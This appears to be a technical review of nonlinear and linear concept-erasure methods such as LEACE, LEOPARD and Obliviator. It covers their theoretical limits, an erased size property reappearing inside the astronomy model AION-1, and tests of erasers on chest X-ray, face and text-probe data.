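Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain why the protection doesn't transfer in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. The kernel method prevents a linear predictor from recovering a concept from the longer list of features, just as LEACE does for the original coordinates, but a predictor that combines those features nonlinearly can still recover it.

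### Matching distributions

If embeddings of bright and dark images have exactly the same distribution, no predictor of any kind can tell them apart. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used this as the goal of a method called LEOPARD. It searches for an orthogonal projection after which every category of the nuisance has the same distribution. For two categories, it measures the remaining difference as

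(average similarity within category 1) + (average similarity within category 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the categories).

LEOPARD uses a Gaussian kernel, which gives two embeddings a similarity that falls from 1 toward 0 as the distance between them grows. With this kernel, the measured difference between two distributions is zero in the full population only if the distributions are identical.

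The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, and gradient descent searches for the best projection of that size. Keeping fewer dimensions removes more of the nuisance but also more of the other information. Since the training doesn't explicitly make the categories' means equal, Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a version that applies an orthogonal form of LEACE first.

LEOPARD needs categories, so an investigator would have to divide brightness into bands. Ten bands would give 45 pairs of distributions to match, and brightness would still vary within each band. The method also assumes that all the information about the nuisance lies in certain directions of the embedding. If a single coordinate contained y + z², where y is the target and z is brightness, a projection could keep or drop that coordinate but couldn't separate the two.

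### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, replaces the projection with a series of small neural networks. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between functions of the embedding and functions of the nuisance. With suitable kernels, HSIC is zero only if the embedding and the nuisance are independent. HSIC also works with continuous variables, so Obliviator could in principle use magnitude directly, but Akbari and colleagues tested it only on categories.

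Each round has two steps:

1. Train a network to transform the embedding so that its output has a low HSIC with the nuisance. The training also rewards a high HSIC with the original embedding, with the network's current input and, if they are available, with the target labels.
2. Search for functions of the network's output that have no covariance with the nuisance features and as much as possible with the information worth keeping. These functions become the input to the next round.

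After every round, the researchers trained new classifiers to predict the nuisance and the target. The curve of target accuracy against nuisance accuracy shows how much useful information each further round of erasure removes.

The Obliviator experiments erased gender from embeddings of biographies, and race (inferred from dialect) from embeddings of two sets of tweets. With frozen BERT embeddings and no target-task labels, the best earlier methods still let nonlinear classifiers predict the erased attribute with accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common category. Obliviator reduced the classifiers' accuracy to about that baseline and preserved more accuracy on the target task throughout erasure.

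The accuracy lost to erasure depended on the embeddings. When Akbari and colleagues used DeepSeek's 7B language model and gave the eraser the profession labels, removing gender only mildly reduced accuracy on professions. Accuracy fell more with BERT's embeddings. They conclude that a steep drop may reflect how a particular model stores information rather than a strong link between the two properties in the world. A better encoder could therefore reduce the accuracy lost when brightness is erased, but it couldn't raise the limit on accuracy set by the correlation between brightness and the target.

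Akbari and colleagues also varied that correlation. In one version of the tweet data, 80% of happy tweets and 20% of sad ones were in African-American English. If the two sentiments are equally common, the correlation between sentiment and dialect is 0.6. Erasure hurt sentiment classification more as the imbalance grew. They attribute this to the skewed sample, which biases the estimate of how strongly the embedding depends on dialect. A simpler explanation is that an eraser fitted to such data has to remove the part of sentiment that dialect predicts. Their experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

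### The most that perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives the maximum amount of information that an eraser can preserve if its output is completely independent of the nuisance. The limit is

H(x | z),

the average uncertainty about the embedding, in bits, that remains once the nuisance is known. An eraser reaches it only if its output and the nuisance together are enough to reconstruct the embedding.

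The hospital example from the previous section shows what this limit leaves out. Half the X-rays are bright, and 90% of the bright ones and 10% of the dark ones show the disease. If the embedding stores both labels, H(x | z) is 0.47 bits. An eraser can reach this limit by giving one output to images that follow the usual association (bright with the disease, or dark without it) and another to images that don't.

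Since 90% of bright images and 90% of dark images receive the first output, the output reveals nothing about brightness. It also reveals nothing about the diagnosis, because half the images with each output show the disease. The representation from the previous section that reveals the diagnosis for 20% of the images also reaches the limit. Among the other 80%, all the bright images and none of the dark ones show the disease, so its output and the brightness together still determine the diagnosis. But its output alone provides 0.2 bits of information about the diagnosis. Two erasers can therefore preserve the same amount of information about the embedding but different amounts about the target.

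The paper also uses earlier results to bound how much an eraser reveals about brightness when it keeps more information than the limit. In this example, any eraser that preserved 1 bit about the embedding would reveal at least 0.53 bits about brightness, and the best one would reveal at most 0.68 bits.

These proofs assume finitely many possible embeddings, a nuisance with finitely many categories, and no embedding that occurs in more than one category. An eraser can reach the limit if every category has the same list of probabilities in some order, as in the hospital example. The paper hypothesizes that this condition is also necessary. When the lists differ, the paper's eraser maps some embeddings to outputs partly at random, which keeps the output independent of the nuisance but loses information.

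On artificial data with known probabilities, this eraser removed the nuisance completely, and with matching categories it also reached the limit. For real word and text embeddings, the researchers had to estimate the probabilities from samples, so perfect erasure was no longer guaranteed.

### Reconstructing everything except the nuisance

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, designed an eraser that aims for the same limit. An encoder network turns the embedding x into a shorter vector, the code c. A decoder network then tries to reconstruct x from c and the true value of the nuisance. Training minimises

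(mean squared reconstruction error) + λ × HSIC(c, z),

where λ sets the strength of the erasure. The decoder already receives z, so the code doesn't need to contain it. To reconstruct the embedding, however, the code does need to contain everything else.

Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of z, no other code that is a function of x and independent of z can contain more information about x. The main step is short. Because c depends only on x and is independent of z, the information that c carries about x is

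I(x; c) = H(x | z) − H(x | c, z).

Perfect reconstruction means that c and z together determine x, so the last term is zero and the code reaches the limit.

The theorem assumes that the nuisance is discrete and that the rest of the embedding's content is independent of it. When the target is confounded, whether the second assumption holds depends on what counts as content. In the hospital example, the content independent of brightness is whether an image follows the usual association between brightness and diagnosis. The ideal code stores only that. By itself it contains no information about the diagnosis, but someone who also knew the brightness could work out the diagnosis. For encoder A with normally distributed y and z, the continuous counterpart is the code y − 0.8z, and a probe predicting y from it has an R² of 0.36. If the target itself counts as content to preserve, the assumption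 fails, and Simai and colleagues acknowledge that no eraser can then keep all of that content.

A simulation of this case used content made up of three unrelated numbers and a nuisance with four categories. The nuisance depended on the first number to an adjustable degree. At every setting, a nonlinear probe on the code identified the category at about the chance rate of 25%. The second and third numbers stayed almost perfectly readable, while the first became harder to read as its link with the nuisance grew stronger.

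On biographies encoded by BERT, the method reduced a nonlinear classifier's accuracy for gender to about 56%, close to the 53.7% from always guessing the more common gender. Accuracy for profession fell from about 80% to about 74%. At similar gender accuracy, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 56% without profession labels and 61% with them. These figures come from the best of five training runs for each method, so a typical run may do worse.

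The proofs for LEOPARD, Obliviator and this autoencoder assume that training reaches its goal. None shows that training on a finite sample will reach it, so the evidence that these methods work comes from tests. Simai and colleagues also tested directly for any remaining dependence, using HSIC on held-out tweets. They never detected it in samples of 1,000 tweets, but with samples of 5,000 they detected it in 13 of 20 samples on one task and 10 of 20 on the other. The erasure was therefore incomplete, although the same test detected dependence in the original BERT embeddings in every sample of 1,000.

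How much can be recovered after erasure also depends on the predictor. On one of the tweet tasks, where guessing would be 50.1% accurate, a neural network identified race from the erased code with 52.9% accuracy, while a method that looks up the most similar known cases reached 57.3%. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, likewise found that flexible predictors could detect traces of a feature that training had suppressed in a small autoencoder. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence of complete erasure, so the next section includes nonlinear attacks on face and X-ray embeddings.

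### How AION-1 uses a galaxy's image

A property can also return after erasure because the network continues to process the embedding. Zhang and colleagues observed this in AION-1 when they erased a measure of galaxies' apparent size rather than brightness.

AION-1 represents its input as tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers, and passes them through 12 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a small network that processes each token separately. A galaxy's photometry supplies nine tokens, eight for its fluxes in optical and infrared bands and one for the Milky Way dust in front of it. An image adds 576 tokens from its central 96 by 96 pixels in four bands.

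In the earlier experiments on 67,755 galaxies, adding images to photometry raised the R² for redshift from 0.869 to 0.931. Most of the improvement came from the first block. Images raised the R² of a linear redshift probe by 0.02 before that block and by 0.07 after it, and the other eleven blocks added about 0.02 more.

To confirm this, Zhang and colleagues gave the network each galaxy's own photometry but another galaxy's image. R² fell to −0.13. When they restored only what the first block would have added with the correct image, R² returned to 0.931.

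Images helped most with dusty galaxies and with those that had a faint fibre magnitude, which measures the light that enters an optical fibre covering 1.5 arcseconds of sky. A galaxy can be faint in the fibre because it delivers little light or because it spreads its light over a larger area. Fibre magnitude therefore mixes brightness with size. To separate them, the researchers subtracted the total magnitude:

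Δm = m_fibre − m_total = −2.5 log₁₀(F_fibre / F_total).

Δm is 0.75 if half the light enters the fibre and 2.5 if a tenth does. Dimming the whole galaxy changes both fluxes by the same factor, so Δm stays the same, although size and brightness may still be correlated across galaxies.

The earlier experiment with compact blobs tested whether AION-1 uses size. Zhang and colleagues also did the opposite, strongly blurring each galaxy to spread out its light. They matched the flux in every band within the central area that the network reads, because matching it over the whole image would have made a typical blob too bright there by a factor of 1.3.

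Overall, R² was 0.556 with the blobs and 0.766 with the blurred images. Both scores are below the 0.869 from photometry alone, so the network was using the misleading images. The blobs hurt predictions most for extended galaxies, while the blur hurt them most for compact ones. With the blurred images, R² was 0.540 for the most compact fifth of galaxies and 0.793 for the most extended fifth. These opposite patterns would be hard to explain if the images hurt predictions only because they looked unnatural, so they are good evidence that AION-1 uses apparent size to predict redshift.

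An attention layer has several parts, called heads, that work in parallel. In the first block, removing the head from which a linear probe could best read size lowered the R² for redshift by less than 0.001, because the other eleven heads also contained information about size. Removing the head with the lowest probe score for size, which also had a weak score for dust (R² = 0.264), lowered the R² for redshift by 0.052. How well a probe can read a property from one part of a network is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's predictions depend on that part.

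### The erased property returns

Zhang and colleagues then used LEACE to erase Δm from the output of the first block. They fitted the eraser to the average of each galaxy's tokens and applied the same map to every token. As a control, they fitted a second eraser to randomly shuffled values of Δm. This eraser also removed one direction, but that direction had no real connection with size. They left the rest of the network unchanged and fitted new linear probes at each later stage.

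| Stage | Size: no eraser | Size: LEACE | Size: shuffled | Redshift: no eraser | Redshift: LEACE | Redshift: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.902 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After attention in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.912 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| Final output | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

The erasure worked at the first block, even on galaxies the researchers had not used to fit it. But one attention layer later, size was almost as readable as if they had never erased it.

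The R² for redshift initially fell by 0.105, but the loss was only 0.006 after the next attention layer. The loss then grew to about 0.05 by the final output, mainly because the later blocks improved the redshift representation less than they normally would. The shuffled eraser lowered R² by only about 0.01 at that point, so most of the loss was not a general effect of removing a direction.

Zhang and colleagues take this as further evidence that the network uses size, and the image substitutions support that view. The loss alone is harder to interpret. Size may correlate with redshift, because more distant galaxies tend to look smaller. If so, erasing size also removes some information about redshift that came from other sources, such as colour. The shuffled eraser doesn't control for this, because shuffling breaks the correlation. It also removes the same number of directions as the real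 eraser, but not necessarily the same amount of variance.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover each token

The probes used the average of a galaxy's tokens, and LEACE's guarantee applies to that average. Since LEACE is an affine map, erasing every token and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and then erasing. If h₁ to h_K are the tokens and s is the galaxy's size, the guarantee is

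P [Cov(h₁, s) + … + Cov(h_K, s)] / K = 0.

The tokens' covariances with size must sum to zero, but none of them has to be zero. For example, suppose a galaxy has two tokens, (s, s) and (s, −s), where s is its size, centered to have mean 0. Their average is (s, 0), so LEACE removes the first coordinate, and the tokens become (0, s) and (0, −s). Their average no longer contains size, but each token still does. If the next attention layer combines them with weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the result is (0, s/2), and a linear probe can recover size again.

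This could explain the result in AION-1, since size returned immediately after an attention layer. Attention could also have used nonlinear traces of size, because its weights depend on the tokens themselves. The experiment shows that size was readable again, but not how, or whether the network rebuilt the representation that LEACE had removed or formed a different one.

Simai and colleagues found a related problem in language models when they altered the state of only one token at a time. If they made the change in an earlier block, later attention to unaltered tokens partly undid it, so they worked on the final layer, just before the model produced its next word. Zhang and colleagues altered every token and still saw the property return, so applying an eraser to the whole input isn't enough.

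Brightness would probably return in AION-1 at least as easily as size did. The photometry tokens contain the fluxes directly, and linear probes recovered magnitudes in three bands with an R² of at least 0.95 before the first block. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with magnitude or flux, so this is a prediction.

Fitting LEACE to individual tokens instead of their average wouldn't solve the problem. If every token is labeled with its galaxy's brightness, the covariance over all tokens is still the average of the covariances at each position, which can cancel. A single map that removes linear information about brightness from every position would have to erase the direction of each position's covariance with brightness, which could take up to 585 of the 768 dimensions for 585 tokens. Using a different map at each position would remove only one dimension from each token, but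 attention could still recover brightness from nonlinear traces.

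## Testing an eraser on data that contain the confound

After erasing brightness, researchers usually fit a new linear probe for brightness and check that it does no better than chance. The probe fails by construction on the images used to fit LEACE, even if the eraser works badly on other images.

He and colleagues measured how much the check can miss, using photographs of faces. The nuisances were attributes such as earrings or blond hair, not brightness. For 85 combinations of target and nuisance and four encoders, a linear probe for the nuisance always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data. On photographs of new people, linear probes averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903. Estimation error could explain the linear probes' slight success. The networks succeeded because LEACE doesn't target nonlinear information.

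A fuller test has seven steps:

1. Use separate images to fit the eraser, to fit the brightness probes and to score everything.
2. Look for brightness with both linear and nonlinear probes.
3. Compare the target's score with the highest score that the erasure allows.
4. Repeat the analysis with an eraser that removes the same number of random directions.
5. Score the target within narrow brightness bins, and brightness among images with similar target values.
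6. Score the target on data in which it is unrelated to brightness.
7. Change brightness alone and measure how far the predictions move.

### Dividing the data

He et al. divided their images into five parts and used each in turn as the test set. They used images from 80% of the remaining people for the eraser and the target probes, and images from the other 20% for the nuisance probes. Each person's images stayed on the same side of every split.

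The nuisance probes need training data that were not used to fit the eraser. A linear probe fitted on the eraser's data would have weights of zero, so it would score at chance on any test set, even one in which brightness was easy to decode.

Astronomers should keep repeated images of one galaxy together in the same way, and they need a sample that represents the whole catalogue. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (Kendiukhov, 2026) describes an initial analysis of AION-1 that used the first rows of a catalogue sorted by sky position. Those rows covered a single small field, and a redshift probe had an R² of 0.48 on them, compared with 0.91 on a random sample.

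### Ceilings and random erasers

After erasure, researchers should divide the target's R² by its ceiling of 1 − ρ², with ρ measured on the test images. An R² clearly above the ceiling suggests that the erasure was incomplete.

A random eraser tests whether removing arbitrary directions would also have lowered the score. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) ran this control on the language model BERT in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They erased grammatical properties and measured how often BERT predicted the right word. Without erasure, its accuracy was 94.1%.

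| Erased property | Method | Projections | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Grammatical role | LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Detailed part of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Detailed part of speech | LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Broad part of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Broad part of speech | LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

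INLP almost destroyed BERT's accuracy in two of the three cases, but random projections lowered it even more, so the drop isn't evidence that BERT relied on those properties. With LEACE, the random projections lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and the real ones always lowered it more.

However, a random eraser is an easy control to beat. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) notes that a random direction among d dimensions has an expected squared overlap of only 1/d with any fixed direction, or 0.13% when d is 768. Brightness may account for far more of the embedding's variance than that. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own control, which matched the number of directions but not the share of the representation they carried.

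The result can also depend on the random draw. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found so much variation between draws that a single one could support a false conclusion. A stronger control would use many draws of directions that carry about as much variance as the erased one. Zhang and colleagues did not match their eraser for shuffled size values in this way.

Even a control with matched variance doesn't reproduce the erased direction's correlation with the target. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used a second test that helps here, giving the true grammatical labels back to the model as extra input after erasure. Accuracy returned to at least 96.6% for all three properties with LEACE, but to only 87.1% for grammatical role with INLP, which had evidently removed other useful information.

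The equivalent for brightness is to fit the target probe on the erased embedding and measured brightness, then compare it with a probe fit on the original embedding and brightness. On encoder A, LEACE leaves y − 0.8z, and adding z back recovers y exactly. If an encoder stores only y, LEACE leaves nothing, and adding z back gives an R² of 0.64 instead of 1. The missing 0.36 is the share of the target's variance that brightness doesn't explain.

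### Brightness bins and target groups

A result for a whole dataset can come mostly from differences between its groups. Kendiukhov found this when testing the brightness estimates of AION-1, which can take as input a map of where the survey's software detected objects. Kendiukhov replaced each galaxy's map with another galaxy's. Across galaxies, the estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with the light inside the substituted map, but for the same galaxy with different maps, the correlation was only 0.09. The larger correlation mainly reflected differences in brightness between galaxies, so it does not show that the model adds up the light inside the map.

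A redshift probe can be fitted once on all the training galaxies and then scored separately within narrow brightness bins. Each bin also needs a brightness-only baseline, because brightness still varies a little inside it. Redshift may also be harder to predict in some bins than in others. Zhang and colleagues checked for this when they divided galaxies into fifths by apparent size. The R² from photometry alone differed by less than 0.07 between the fifths, so differences in difficulty couldn't explain the much larger effects of their altered images.

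The investigator should also look for brightness among images with the same target value. For yes-or-no labels, He and colleagues use the conditional AUROC:

conditional AUROC = (m₁A₁ + m₀A₀) / (m₁ + m₀).

A₁ is the AUROC for the nuisance among cases that have the target, and A₀ is the AUROC among cases that don't. The weights m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of pairs in each group with one case that has the nuisance and one that doesn't. A score of 0.5 is chance, but the average can be near 0.5 even when the nuisance is easy to read in one group, so both A₁ and A₀ need reporting.

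Across the whole dataset, the target label by itself already reveals something about the nuisance. As before, β is the share of cases with the nuisance that have the target, minus the share of those without it that do. Ranking cases by their target label alone gives an AUROC for the nuisance of

½ + |β|/2.

He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling. If an embedding contains no information about the nuisance beyond what the target implies, no probe can score above the ceiling, so a higher score proves conditional leakage. A lower score doesn't rule out leakage, because an eraser can disrupt comparisons between the two target groups while leaving the nuisance predictable within each group.

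The same reasoning applies to R² when brightness and redshift are continuous. In the running example, y alone explains 64% of the variance in brightness, so the ceiling is 64%. After LEACE, encoder A's output explains none of the variance, but y and the output together still determine brightness exactly.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

The main experiment by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The target was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. These figures give a β of about 0.77 and an imputation ceiling of 0.886.

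The main encoder was RAD-DINO, which learned from chest X-rays without labels. He and colleagues tried to detect the tube with logistic regression and a small neural network, and used validation data to choose between them. For the scores within diagnosis groups, these probes also received the true diagnosis. The table gives AUROCs on new patients.

| What the probe predicts | No eraser | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
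|---|---|---|---|
| Chest tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Chest tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Chest tube, within diagnosis groups, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE would pass both of the usual checks. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, and the best probe on new patients scored 0.804, below the ceiling of 0.886. But among patients with the same diagnosis, a probe could still identify the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. This is above the chance threshold of 0.578, which the researchers obtained by shuffling the tube labels within each diagnosis group of the probe's training data.

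The score for all patients is also misleading when used to compare the two erasers. TC-LEACE, which removes only the tube information within diagnosis groups, scores 0.857 against 0.804 for LEACE, so it appears to leave more tube information behind. Within those groups, the two are practically equal. The difference arises because TC-LEACE keeps the association between tube and diagnosis, which anyone who knows the diagnosis could use anyway.

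LEACE lowered the linear pneumothorax probe's AUROC by 0.176, and TC-LEACE lowered it by 0.042. Comparisons between a patient with a tube and one without accounted for 0.128 of LEACE's loss, or about 73%. The researchers' formula, using only the original embeddings, had predicted a loss of 0.146 from these comparisons. For yes-or-no targets, such a prediction can replace the 1 − ρ² ceiling.

LEACE causes the loss by turning the tube from evidence for a pneumothorax into evidence against it. Before erasure, the linear probe distinguished patients with a pneumothorax and a tube from patients with neither with an AUROC of about 0.95. For patients with an untreated pneumothorax, and so no tube, the AUROC was about 0.89. After LEACE, the figures were 0.61 and 0.81. After TC-LEACE, they were 0.89 and 0.85, so TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without a tube.

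The neural network's score fell by only 0.021 after LEACE. Most of the information about the diagnosis was therefore still in the embedding, but in a form that a linear probe couldn't use.

He and colleagues then tested how much of the leakage came from estimation error. They refitted each eraser with the test images included, so that its guarantee held almost exactly on those images. After LEACE, logistic regression still identified the tube with AUROCs of 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, the AUROCs were 0.502 and 0.483. The linear leakage that remained after LEACE thus came from its goal, as the theorem in an earlier section implies.

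Residualising, which subtracts the part of the embedding that the tube label predicts, made the problem worse. The neural network's AUROC within diagnosis groups rose from 0.877 to 0.944, and with two other encoders it rose from 0.814 to 0.880 and from 0.803 to 0.946. As with confound leakage, subtracting a multiple of the tube label can add information about the tube to coordinates that had none.

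The experiment has several weaknesses. Each test set had only about 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, and these accounted for roughly half the weight in the conditional AUROC. Such images were so scarce in the validation data that the researchers had to choose the probe by its score on all patients. For the encoder BiomedCLIP, this sometimes led them to choose logistic regression, which gave an AUROC of 0.648 within diagnosis groups after LEACE, compared with 0.731 for the neural network alone. The researchers had also explored these X-rays before settling on their hypotheses.

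A chest tube is a visible object that is either present or absent, while brightness is continuous and affects the whole image, so the sizes of these effects don't transfer to brightness. The conflict between overall and within-target erasure still applies because it follows from the covariances, whatever the nuisance looks like.

### Pairs of facial attributes

The face experiments tested whether the same pattern holds for weaker associations. The data came from CelebA, which has 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no labels per photograph. He and colleagues developed their hypotheses on photographs of a fifth of the people and did not examine the rest until the main experiment. They chose 100 pairs of target and nuisance labels in advance, and 85 had enough photographs of every combination of the two labels. The values of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.684, and the highest was for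 smiling and high cheekbones.

After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged 0.860 to 0.900 across the four encoders, so between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original excess over chance remained. Scoring everyone together made little difference, unlike in the X-ray experiment. The overall AUROC exceeded the conditional one by only about 0.003 on average, though the gap grew with |β|.

One of the hypotheses failed. The researchers had predicted that TC-LEACE would reduce the part of the linear probe's loss that comes from comparing people with and without the nuisance. Averaged over the 85 pairs, it did so for every encoder, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.039. But they had planned twelve tests on these data, and correcting for all twelve raised the p-values to between 0.056 and 0.109.

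The average combines very different cases. Among the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where |β| averaged 0.226, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss. Among the third with the weakest associations, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it removes an extra direction. Conditional erasure is therefore most worth trying when the nuisance and the target are strongly related, as brightness and redshift often are.

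### When the test reverses the correlation

Matching or reweighting can produce a test set in which brightness and the target are unrelated. The eraser and the probe, both fitted on the original data, should not be refitted, because the test is meant to measure how well they work when brightness and the target are no longer related.

Some researchers go further and reverse the correlation, which seems stricter but has a problem. The encoder that outputs z and a noisy copy of y is an example. The table gives R² for probes fitted at ρ = 0.8 and tested at three correlations.

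| Embedding | ρ′ = 0.8 | ρ′ = 0 | ρ′ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.74 | 0.04 | −0.65 |
| After erasing z (LEACE) | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| After erasing z − 0.8y | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

After LEACE, the fitted prediction is 0.26 times the noisy copy minus 0.21 times z, so if two images have the same target value, the probe predicts a lower value for the brighter one. This hurts the probe at the original correlation and helps it once the correlation reverses. At ρ′ = −0.8, LEACE appears to be the best method, although only the probe in the last row ignores brightness. A probe given only brightness could do even better there, since predicting −0.8z gives an R² of 0.64.

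This has happened with VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about photographs. Its designers arranged the data so that the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, and the two distributions ended up roughly inverted. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that many published methods exploited this inversion, deliberately or not. For some types of question, very simple baselines, including one that answered at random, beat the best published results.

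Two habits had made the problem hard to notice. Many researchers chose their settings on the test set, which favours methods that invert the training pattern. They also retrained their models on more balanced data before measuring ordinary performance, and such data contain little of the pattern to invert.

The safest course is to choose the settings elsewhere and test one fitted probe at several correlations, including zero. Even then, a constant score doesn't prove that the probe ignores brightness. After LEACE on encoder A, the prediction is y − 0.8z. Its error is always 0.8z, so R² is 0.36 in all three columns, although the prediction depends heavily on brightness. An edit that changes only brightness would reveal that dependence.

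### Editing the nuisance alone

Klein (2026) used such edits on text in *Decodability Is Not Validity*. A simple example explains the title. If y and z are each 0 or 1, the scores y and y + 0.5z both have an AUROC of 1, because each ranks every positive case above every negative one, but only the second score changes when z changes.

Klein probed two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in four settings:

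- whether a restaurant review praises the service, with its opinion of the food as the nuisance
- whether a biography describes a surgeon or a nurse, with gender as the nuisance
- whether a product review is negative, with words such as "not" as the nuisance
- whether a product review is negative, with first-person wording as the nuisance

In the training data, the nuisance agreed with the target in 50%, 70% or 90% of cases. With both labels balanced, these shares correspond to correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. Klein calculated the ordinary AUROC for the target and three measures of how much a probe depended on the nuisance.

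The leak measure tests how well the target probe's score separates texts with the same target value by their nuisance value. It computes an AUROC for each target value and averages the distances from 0.5. The conditional AUROC of He and colleagues uses a new probe trained to predict the nuisance, so it measures how much nuisance information the embedding contains, not how much an existing target probe uses.

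The conflict measure is the AUROC for the target among texts in which the target and the nuisance z disagree. The correlation between the two is fully reversed in these texts, so a probe that output −z would score 1. Klein therefore treats the measure as a stress test and not as evidence that a probe is valid.

The counterfactual measure uses pairs of texts that differ only in the nuisance:

(average change in the probe's score) / (difference in average score between the two target classes).

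A value of 0 means no average shift, and 1 means that editing the nuisance shifts the score as much as changing the target class would. Two language models checked each edit, and both had to classify it as changing only the nuisance. Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms as a placebo.

At 90% agreement, probes with practically the same accuracy had very different counterfactual scores. For surgeons and nurses in Qwen, 65 probes were statistically equivalent to the best one, and their scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. For restaurant reviews, the range was 0.54 to 0.83, so rewriting only the remarks about food could move the "service" score most of the way to the opposite class. Placebo edits typically moved the scores by 0.01 to 0.06.

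Accuracy did not predict which probes were safer. Its rank correlation with the counterfactual measure ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings. Correct responses to the target did not predict safety either. Edits to the service remarks strongly changed the outputs of all the most accurate restaurant probes, regardless of how sensitive those probes were to food.

First-person wording is about equally common in negative and positive product reviews, while words such as "not" are about twice as common in negative ones. Yet after training at 90% agreement, probes depended more on first-person wording (typically 0.12 to 0.17) than on negation (0.05 to 0.06). The correlation in the probe's training data therefore mattered more than the one in ordinary language.

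When the target and the nuisance were unrelated in training, most of the average shift disappeared, but individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. For Qwen on the restaurant reviews, the typical average shift was 0.07, while the typical size of the individual changes was 0.25. A brightness test should also report both figures, because dimming an image might raise some redshift predictions and lower others.

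Klein also tried a form of conditional erasure, removing the differences in average embedding that the nuisance caused within each target class. For the biographies in Qwen, this left accuracy almost unchanged and reduced the counterfactual measure from 0.22 to 0.07. Selecting probes by the conflict measure also lowered sensitivity wherever the most accurate probe had been sensitive, and the average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012.

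These results come from linear probes on two language models. Some of the edits changed more than they should have. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits; one flagged 12% as faulty and the other flagged 22%.

### Editing brightness

The same measure works for brightness if the investigator raises z by one standard deviation, holds the target fixed and records the change in the prediction. In the running example, the original probe uses the noisy copy and z, and its prediction changes by 0.59. After LEACE the change is −0.21, and after erasing z − 0.8y it is zero. On encoder A, LEACE moves the change from 0 to −0.8, so the best linear probe for y depends on brightness after erasure but didn't before.

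Real edits of brightness are less exact, because dimming an image also changes its noise. They need to be compared with a placebo edit of similar size, such as rotating the galaxy, which leaves its brightness and redshift unchanged.

A model may also receive brightness through several inputs. Kendiukhov moved AION-1's map of detected objects by 25 pixels without changing the image, and the median flux estimate fell from 6.71 to 1.55 units. Changing the galaxy's recorded sky position, as a placebo, had almost no effect. In another test, the average image-based estimate of a galaxy's magnitude in one band was off by about 0.07. Adding false catalogue fluxes for three other bands increased the error to 0.62.

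If an investigator dims the image but leaves the catalogue fluxes unchanged, a small response wouldn't show that the model ignores brightness, because the model could have relied on the catalogue. A proper edit has to scale every input that carries brightness by the same factor.

Edits can also test the embedding without a probe. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) uses a nuisance-to-signal ratio. The numerator is the variance of the embedding's coordinates when edits change only the nuisance, and the denominator is the coordinates' mean squared change when edits change only the target.

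Each image in this experiment showed a small coloured shape among 10 to 50 others. The target was that shape's colour and form, and the nuisance was the other shapes. Embeddings of the whole image had ratios between 7 and 15, while a learned weighting that concentrated on the relevant patches gave a ratio of about 0.3. The main reason for the difference is that if a target edit changes M of N patches, a plain average keeps only M/N of the change. Overall brightness alters every patch, so averaging wouldn't dilute it in the same way.

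Nobody can give a real galaxy a different redshift and leave everything else about it unchanged, so this ratio requires artificial images.

### Images with known factors

A simulator allows the strictest test because the investigator knows every factor behind each image, sets the correlations between the factors and can change one at a time. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) used a simulator that imitates a particle detector. Each image has four layers of 64 by 64 pixels, and three numbers determine its pattern. Two describe the pattern's shape, and the third, the particle's energy, sets the overall intensity.

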